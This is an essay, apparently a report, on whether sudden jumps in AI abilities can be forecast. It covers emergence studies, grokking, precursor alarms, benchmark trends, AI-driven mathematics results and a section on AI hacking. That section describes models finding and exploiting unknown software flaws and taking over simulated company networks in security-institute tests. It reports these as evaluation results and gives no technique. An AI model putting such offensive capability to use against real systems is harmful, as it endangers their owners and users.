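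Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion weights, when scores jumped. For Google's LaMDA, the jump came at 68 billion. Models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

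Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training method was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance without the suggested change of design, so in this case the method had only needed more scale.

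The model size at which an ability appears can change. Wei and colleagues note that training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. They add that other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. Better training data can also let abilities appear in smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. (Rylan Schaeffer is not the Schaeffer who wrote about computer Go.) Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. If a test gives credit only when all k tokens are right, a model that gets each one right with probability p scores about p^k, as with the ten-word phone command. For a five-digit answer, raising p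 from 20% to 60% lifts accuracy from 0.03% to 8%, and raising it to 90% lifts accuracy to 59%. The weakest of these models would usually score zero on a 200-question test, although it gets about one answer in 3,000 right.

The group checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, since both scores are very common and would account for many cases anyway.

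Some jumps remain even under a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam that used the probability a model gave to the right choice, which can rise gradually. Performance still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, then rose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still treats the question as contested. The evidence suggests that strict scoring produces many of the reported jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not all of them.

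Even where Schaeffer and his co-authors are right, it is still hard to predict when a model will become useful, because users often apply the strict, all-or-nothing score themselves. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one serious bug may not run. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 98% of steps right finishes 13% of the time, and one that gets 99% right finishes 37% of the time. A forecaster who tracks success per step can anticipate the improvement, but has to predict that rate to within a fraction of a percentage point to say when the model will become useful.

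Someone also has to choose the smoother measure beforehand. Schaeffer and colleagues started with tasks on which large models had already succeeded, so their work, like the three case histories, doesn't show how often such a measure gives a false alarm.

### Progress hidden inside a network

Some jumps happen while a single network trains, with no change in its size or data. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task in which each example is a random string of, say, 50 zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones at three secret positions is odd or even. A network that has found two of the three positions still does no better than guessing. The error usually stays near 50% for a long time and then drops quickly to zero.

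The group showed mathematically that training strengthens the network's response to the secret positions little by little. For a simplified network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the training time, although the weights are moving towards the solution throughout. If the network were instead trying combinations at random until it hit the right one, some runs would succeed early, but none did in a million trials. Further evidence against random search is that the time to success depended mainly on the network's random starting weights and much less on the order of the examples.

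Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed the inner workings of such a network. They trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of those right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got nearly all the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

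The group found that the finished network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the result, using five speeds of rotation. They then removed those five rotations from the output of earlier versions of the network. Until about pass 1,400 this did little harm, because the network had memorised its examples. From then until pass 9,400 it did more and more damage, which showed that the network was relying increasingly on the rotations, even though the intact network's scores on both old and new sums stayed flat. The score on new sums jumped only after that, as training removed the memorised answers.

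An internal measure can therefore change steadily behind a sudden jump, but the group found this one only by studying the finished network, which showed them which five rotations to watch. They write that they cannot predict when a jump will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, researchers usually work out a measure from the trained network and then apply it to earlier versions. The delay also depended on how many of the possible sums the network was trained on. With enough of them, its scores on old and new sums improved together.

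### Predicting jumps from weaker models

A forecaster needs a measure that works before any model has the ability. One option is to make the strict test far more sensitive. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. This can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts from one that never succeeds, which an ordinary test cannot do. Small models improved steadily even at such low success rates, and their success followed its own scaling law. On some tasks, though, progress sped up with size in a way that the standard formula could not fit, so a forecast would have predicted the ability too late. The method also needs a quick, automatic way to check answers, which few tasks outside mathematics and programming have.

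Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made the jump happen earlier instead. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. A model that does no better than guessing when it sees a few examples in its instructions may do much better after fine-tuning on thousands. The group fine-tuned versions of a model with 3 billion weights on different amounts of data, and recorded how low the model's loss had to be before its score began to rise. More fine-tuning data meant that weaker models could make the jump. The group fitted a curve to this relation,

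E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and k, α and C are constants that the fit supplies. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a model's instructions. This predicted where larger, ordinary models would make the jump.

The method made accurate predictions on all four tasks the group tried, but only a short way ahead. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, it worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute needed for the jump. On the other two tasks, it needed models trained on about half that compute, and predictions from weaker models failed. If the largest training runs use four times as much compute each year, a quarter of the compute gives a year's warning and half gives six months. Snell and colleagues point out that once a score has started to rise,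 developers have predicted it across a thousandfold increase in compute.

They also forecast when the jump would come on a much harder set of programming problems, on which all three LLaMA 2 models from Meta scored under 0.2%. Their estimate was most likely about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 had only 70 billion, so nobody could check the forecast. Because the larger models had already made the jump on all four of the main tasks, the study doesn't show how often the method predicts a jump that never comes.

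In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on common benchmarks, without training any models themselves. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the differences in scores, and the main one, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, which is why a plot of all models against compute looks messy.

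The group then related success on supposedly emergent tasks to these factors, using 47 weaker models to fit most of the curves and 30 stronger ones to test them. Jumps that had looked sudden with five models became smooth S-shaped curves with dozens. The predictions for the stronger models were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone. The group published its formulas in May 2024, and they also held for 20 new models released between then and September, including one from Meta with 405 billion weights.

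This is good evidence because the forecasts came first, but it covers only four months. The method also needs at least a few models that already do slightly better than guessing. It estimates what a model with given general scores will be able to do on a specific task, so predicting when an ability will appear also requires a forecast of when someone will build a model with those scores.

Less favourable evidence came in 2025, when Kyunghyun Cho, who had worked on the Montreal translation system, re-examined published data on how task scores relate to loss with Nicholas Lourie and Michael Hu. Only 39% of the tasks followed a simple predictable trend, and small changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different dataset, could change the trend completely. This is compatible with the successes above, because studies that introduce a method tend to test it on tasks with predictable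 trends. A forecaster with a new task can't select for this, so a smooth fit to a few early points is weak evidence of how later scores will behave.

### A scored forecast for single training runs

Unlike these studies, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, July 2026) measured false alarms. It studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", a model with this ability predicts "Dalloway". Earlier research had shown that transformers do this with two parts of the network. The previous-token head records which word came before each word, and the induction head uses these records to find the earlier "Mrs" and copy what followed. Because the induction head depends on the previous-token head, the previous-token head should appear first.

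Howe trained 30 small transformers, identical except for their random starting weights, on an artificial language with many repeated passages. He counted a model as able to use repetition to predict the next word once repetition raised the probability of the correct word about sevenfold in two tests in a row. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. An alarm went off when a model's previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one, reached a fixed strength. This typically happened 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the models triggered the alarm in almost exactly the order in which they gained the ability.

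A rule based on ordinary training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump was already under way. Correlation alone would not have shown this difference between the two signals.

To measure false alarms, Howe built networks that could not acquire the ability. Ten trained on a version of the language without repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, too few for the two parts to work together. None set off the alarm. He also used half of the 30 successful runs to calculate a prediction interval, a range of steps within which the event should fall about 90% of the time. The interval was 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the full spread of event times, and it contained the event in all 15 of the other runs.

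He then publicly committed to the rule before training new networks. The interval was right in all ten runs with wider networks and less repetition, and in nine of ten with a new artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm.

Howe also tried to break his rule with a language in which the next word depends on the last two, so that a previous-token head is useful whether or not anything repeats. The alarm went off falsely in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring a second sign at the same moment, a slight early improvement in copying, fixed this. The combined alarm, which Howe had specified beforehand, gave no false alarms in either kind of language and typically gave 1,900 steps of warning in the new one.

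The right choice of alarm gave no false alarms on any of the 33 blocked networks. Even if those were independent cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. But they are many copies of a few kinds of failure, and the trap language shows how much one new kind can matter.

The fixed delay of 975 steps failed as well. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, the gap between alarm and event more than doubled. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the way to the event, so he replaced the delay with a ratio:

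time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. This rule was right in all five runs of another blind test. It is much less precise, though. For an alarm at step 5,500, the range is almost 1,400 steps wide, not far short of the 1,750-step spread among the original 30 networks. The ratio is therefore mainly useful when the training set-up has changed and nobody knows the usual time of the event.

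Evidence from published models supports the order of events but not the timing. In seven series of models from three families, the previous-token head formed before the ability appeared. An early version of OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the head but showed no sign of the ability. The timing lacks support because developers usually publish only one training run per set-up, so there are no repeated runs to compare.

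Howe says he has not shown that the method works for the largest models. He tested one ability, mostly in networks with two layers, on a single home graphics card. The method needs a known precursor, and nobody has found one for most of the abilities that worry people. Howe also tested a general signal on the grokking problem that required no knowledge of the mechanism. It first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then produced false alarms on new networks. A company that trains one enormous model also has no blocked copies for measuring false alarms, though Howe thinks companies could make some by leaving out the training data that an ability needs.

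Even if the 84% ratio held for a large model, the alarm would come only about nine days before an ability that appears on day 60 of a training run. That would be enough time to pause the run but not enough for a government to prepare.

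## Benchmark records and the fast progress in mathematics since 2024

People outside AI companies have to judge progress from published benchmark scores, usually by plotting the best score so far against the date. They cannot train dozens of copies of a commercial model and watch an ability appear, as Howe did with his small networks.

### What a flat line can mean

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results on 3,765 benchmarks for language and image processing. Only about half had scores from three or more dates. The group used a program to sort 1,079 curves by shape, each with at least five entries over at least a year. Of these, 460 (43%) rose steadily, 378 (35%) rose early and then went flat, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat before a late jump.

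Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 39% eventually jumped. This is probably higher than the true share of stalls that end in a breakthrough, because benchmarks on which nobody beat the first few scores had too few entries to be in the sample. The classes also depend on hindsight, because a flat curve counts as stalled until it jumps.

Ott and colleagues give three reasons why a benchmark record may stay flat. Methods may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest, or scores may have reached the test's ceiling, which can be below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. The speech recognition record after 2004 is an example of lost interest, since NIST stopped running the test.

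A test can also be too hard to register progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

Testers have tried to estimate the most a model can solve by letting it attempt the same problems many times. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. The estimate of less than 70% was fair for the models of the time, but later models reached 94% by September 2026.

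### Many tests on one scale

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, so a long record requires joining several of them. Ho and colleagues do this with a formula much like the one for Elo ratings. A model with ability C, taking a test of difficulty D, should score

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is large if the questions are all about equally hard. A program looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

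The best models' estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), even though the program receives no dates. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 3 and an α of 4, and ability rises at this pace.

| Year | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 3% |
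| 3 | 2.65 | 20% |
| 4 | 3.20 | 69% |
| 5 | 3.75 | 95% |

Progress at a constant rate produces two years of near-zero scores and then a rise from 3% to 69% over the next two. Some of the late jumps that Ott and colleagues found may have happened this way. The method works worst on the newest tests, which are the ones forecasters most need it for. Ho and colleagues think that it overestimates how hard these tests are, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet.

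Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it and GPT-5.6 Sol four. Gaps this small depend on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1 on a rival index. Even on a single test, the set-up can affect the score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard set-up.

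The slope over several years is more reliable. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. The index gained 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, which is the same pace. Its growth therefore sped up once, in 2024, and had not changed pace again by September 2026.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a scale that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the task lengths. It then fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes 80% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of 160-minute tasks has a horizon of about 40 minutes, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. METR's first estimate, in March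 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predict the time horizon fairly well:

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. An ability gain of 0.55 units a year makes the horizon double about every four months, which is faster than METR's figure. The speed-up of 2024 would explain at least part of the difference. Extending the formula to GPT-6 Astra gives a rough estimate of 20 to 40 hours, rough because it extrapolates well beyond the models used for the fit.

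### Mathematics from school problems to open conjectures

People could follow the breakthrough in mathematics month by month. As late as 2021, AI systems struggled with simple word problems from primary school, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). High-school mathematics was still a challenge in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. The last column of the table gives the time before May 2026, when an AI first settled a famous open problem by itself.

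| Date | Step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's programs reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 22 months |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve slightly improves the best known results on 23 of 67 problems | 12 months |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard; best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is about 5% | 10 months |
| October 2025 | 13% on Tier 4 | 7 months |
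| January 2026 | 31% on Tier 4 | 4 months |
| March 2026 | 38% on Tier 4; four models can solve one of Epoch AI's open problems | 2 months |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's model disproves the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946 | |
| September 2026 | 97.6% on Tier 4 | |
| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes results on 372 open problems | |
| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude | |

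Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, with 50 problems that can take experts weeks. The first and last scores come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), which also reports that Astra later solved the last remaining problem that no model had solved. The scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

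The final jump is partly due to corrections to the benchmark. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 12 problems were corrected and seven others removed on 12 June 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% in March by solving 18 of 48 problems. If no model could get credit for the faulty problems, GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about 60% of the sound ones.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of those 48 problems, which raised the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. The scores show no sign of this, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, though with so few problems the difference may be chance.

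All FrontierMath problems in these tiers have known answers. Progress on open problems was harder to judge, since a problem may be open only because nobody has tried it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of questions posed by Paul Erdős, and he marked 111 of them as solved between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Some had been solved years before without anyone noticing. From October 2025, AI tools helped to get about 100 more marked as solved, though Scientific American reports that this was mostly by finding forgotten papers. In at least two cases, a model constructed an original proof with little human help.

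After the unit distance result in May, the pace rose quickly. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5, and on 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had tried. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One result ruled out a region that mathematicians had never been able to exclude for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

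*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. By AI Impacts' measure, this is at least 34 years of progress in half a year, more than either of AlphaFold's jumps in protein structure prediction.

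The ranking may exaggerate this. A problem solved in 1995 has had less time to collect mentions as an open problem, so the list probably leaves out some early successes and makes the old pace look too slow. But even at the record pace of four a year, 32 problems would have taken eight years. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI results were counterexamples to conjectures, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

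### Which steps gave warning

The olympiad medals, silver in 2024 and gold in 2025, came early but were hard to interpret. Contest problems have short solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, and the people who set them know that a solution exists, so it was reasonable to expect the medals to lead only to better contest results. Still, forecasters who had given the gold medal a chance of a few percent had good reason to revise their other forecasts for mathematics in the month it was won, ten months before the unit distance result.

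AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, was closer to research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes its gains as small, and most research problems do not consist of improving a number. Its results resemble the first Toronto result in speech recognition, a modest record that meant little until others followed. The mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve published their results only in November 2025, which cuts the useful lead time from twelve months to six.

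The rise in Tier 4 scores was the most informative sign. In March 2026, a forecaster extending a straight line through the July 2025 and March 2026 scores would have predicted 62% for September. The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use gives 79% from the same two scores. Both predictions were too low, but the second was close enough to be useful, and a forecaster who knew about the faulty problems would have predicted a higher score. By January 2026, the best score had risen sixfold in six months and models had begun to produce original proofs. Together, these signs were visible about four months before the unit distance result and nine months before the October release.

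The general index showed no such early sign. It kept rising at 15 points a year while AI work in mathematics went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on the index's mathematics tests alone, only four points above its overall score. Test scores rose smoothly while the number of solved problems jumped, as expected when a steadily growing skill crosses a threshold. OpenAI also contributed to the jump by trying thousands of problems, a scale no published attempt had reached before.

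The results of even a careful test on open problems were easy to misunderstand. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce their successes but rarely their failures, costs or human help. They therefore chose 68 of the most interesting unsolved Erdős problems and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none.

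Weeks later OpenAI published its 372 results. The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's model succeeded on about 9% of the problems it tried, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Two successes in 68 could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 1% and 10%, and Bloom had picked hard problems and required computer-checkable proofs. A success rate of a few percent would produce only a few theorems from 68 problems but hundreds from 4,000.

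The rule applied earlier to eight other cases would have given a warning for mathematics by July 2024, when a large company used a new method to set a record on a public test. The breakthrough followed within two years. Including mathematics would bring the count to three misleading warnings out of nine, but this barely changes the estimate because mathematics was put on the list for having succeeded.

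### High scores and unreliable answers

A model that can solve research problems may still fail at easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions about tasks such as counting mugs in a picture or reordering letters, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The group asked each model every question six times and estimated how often it would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in all.

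The third column shows what the sixteen-answer score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | One try | Sixteen tries, if independent | Sixteen tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

GPT-6 Astra, which solved all but one of the Tier 4 problems at its launch, did not reliably solve about one problem family in six. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on one try, but by 29.4 points when all sixteen tries must be correct. An ordinary benchmark would therefore make the two look nearly equal to someone who needs the right answer every time. The measured sixteen-try scores are well above what they would be if errors were independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on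 a few questions and get the rest right. Errors in speech recognition clustered in a similar way among speakers.

The exam makes models look somewhat worse than they are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in each family correctly, which is below the best models' score on one try. Nobody asked the same person sixteen times, so the study has no human figure for consistency. Errors in reading images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models got between 83% and 97% of families entirely right.

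### Reasoning training and proof checkers

The speed-up in Epoch AI's index began around the time companies started training models to reason. These models write out a long series of steps before answering, and training reinforces the kinds of steps that lead to correct answers. Mathematics suits this method because a program can quickly check millions of numerical answers. OpenAI released its first models of this kind in September 2024.

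The ability scores that Ho and colleagues estimated allow a rough comparison of models with and without reasoning training. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 1.77. The small reasoning model o1-mini, released four months later, scores 2.16, a gain that would normally take more than eight months. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, reached only 2.09 in February 2025. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

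Kelly and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning more cleanly by varying only how long a given model reasons. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of mathematical and symbol-handling families it got entirely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On images it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Reasoning helps far more with symbols than with images, which fits the order in which abilities arrived. A forecaster who noticed in late 2024 that the new method depended on checkable answers could have guessed that mathematics would be among the first fields to change.

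Proof checkers extend this to problems without a numerical answer. In Lean, the most widely used checker, a person or model writes a proof in a formal language and a small program verifies every step. DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024 learned by trial and error in Lean, using only the checker's feedback. But the two companies' gold-medal models of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and only 42% of the 372 results of October 2026 came with a complete Lean proof. Models can therefore find proofs without a checker, and reasoning training looks like the more important of the two causes. Companies disclose too little to show how much they also use Lean in training.

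Checkers matter more after a model has produced a proof. A tool that is wrong nine times in ten would be useless for most purposes, but in mathematics a user can discard the failures automatically, so a useful tool can be far less reliable than a driverless car must be. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier Lean-based program that tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, a success rate under 3%. Even the proofs without a full Lean version held up fairly well. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its results and repaired 14.

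## Hacking and code-breaking: which signals came before the advances of 2026

In hacking, as in mathematics, a program can check automatically whether an attempt worked, so a model that usually fails can still be useful. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company kept it from general release. The signs that came before Mythos can help test whether the indicators from speech recognition, translation and Go also work for a dangerous capability.

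### Hacking scores from 2023 to early 2026

The usual test of hacking skill is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a person or program breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and proves it by retrieving hidden text. When researchers published Cybench, a set of 40 such exercises, in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of them. Mythos Preview solved every one, according to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

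The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023, according to digit.fyi. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives just over 10% for early 2024 and 50% for late 2025, so scores hardly moved for a year and then rose quickly. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that usually requires more than ten years of experience.

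Meanwhile, programs were getting better at finding flaws in real software. The table lists the main signs and how long before Mythos Preview each became public.

| Public since | Sign | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Google's Big Sleep program finds an unknown flaw in a widely used database | 17 months |
| August 2025 | Programs in a DARPA contest find 86% of planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier | 8 months |
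| December 2025 | OpenAI reports a rise from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag tests in three months | 4 months |
| December 2025 | The AI Security Institute reports that the length of task models can complete doubles about every eight months | 4 months |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 finds about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software | 2 months |

OpenAI forecast from its scores that the rise would continue, and said in December 2025 that it would prepare as if each new model might be able to break into well-defended systems. Mythos Preview appeared four months later, so the warning was sound. But OpenAI gave no date or probability, so its forecast is as hard to score as Thompson's prediction about automatic transcription.

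The AI Security Institute had the best data for forecasting a date. It measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, while METR's similar measure for software tasks uses 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

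The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. If this means that the model had an 80% length of at least eight hours, it came more than a year ahead of even the faster trend. Eight hours is 30 times the figure for Sonnet 4.5, or almost five doublings. The eight-month trend would have reached it around the start of 2029, and the 4.7-month trend in about August 2027.

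This lead is a rough estimate because it is based on only six tasks. It would also be smaller if another model was ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, which is possible. Still, the institute found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly exceeded its trends. It could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

The institute had also warned readers not to treat its curve as a prediction, and it made the February estimate internally. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, a security adviser called the new doubling time of about four months "an alarm bell", but Mythos Preview already existed by then. Outsiders relying on the published eight-month figure in March 2026 would have expected steady progress and several more years before models could do a full day of expert work.

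### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The most specific sign was the 500 flaws that Opus 4.6 found. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, much as one part of Howe's small networks had to form before another could work. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but could hardly exploit them. In a test on known flaws in Firefox, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview also found far more flaws than Opus 4.6, with Anthropic counting thousands within a few weeks.

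Part of that jump could be a threshold effect, since one mistake can ruin an exploit that takes many steps. But the jump is too large to come from a small improvement per step. If each model made 300 attempts, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 60%. Under the formula used earlier for phone commands, the failure rate per step would have to fall about tenfold, almost regardless of the number of steps. With 500 attempts each, it would have to fall about fivefold.

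The standard benchmark showed a much smaller change. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so the failure rate fell by only about half. Someone who had known the CyberGym score in advance would have expected a useful improvement, but probably not a ninetyfold increase in working Firefox exploits.

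Longer exercises are closer to a real attack. The AI Security Institute runs two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model starts with access to one machine and has to take over the rest. Mythos Preview completed one of them, which involves 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, which suggests a common cause, such as more compute and better reasoning training, rather than a technique known to only one laboratory. The networks had no active defenders, so these results do not measure how the models would perform against a security team that was responding.

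No model had completed the second range when the institute first tested Mythos Preview, but a newer version of the same model later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A company can change a model's abilities between public releases, so test results from launch may be out of date within weeks.

### Coding ability or hacking tests as the better predictor

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026) attributes the new hacking skills to general improvements in reasoning and understanding code, not to special training. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. If hacking is mostly a by-product of coding skill, forecasters could track coding scores, which are more plentiful than hacking scores and which companies have a commercial reason to publish.

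The long-run trends support this. METR's results imply that the length of software task models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7-month doubling time for hacking. But coding scores did not show the jump of April 2026. When the AI Security Institute added Mythos Preview to METR's software series, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, but the model far exceeded the institute's own hacking trend. The general capabilities index similarly did not show the breakthrough in mathematics.

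The hacking tests showed the jump, but they had almost reached their ceiling by then. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. This limit makes the results understate what the newest models can do, but without it those models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a task length. On the cyber ranges, where the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, it found that performance would probably still have improved with more, which an attacker with money could buy.

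### The RSA record and the lack of attempts

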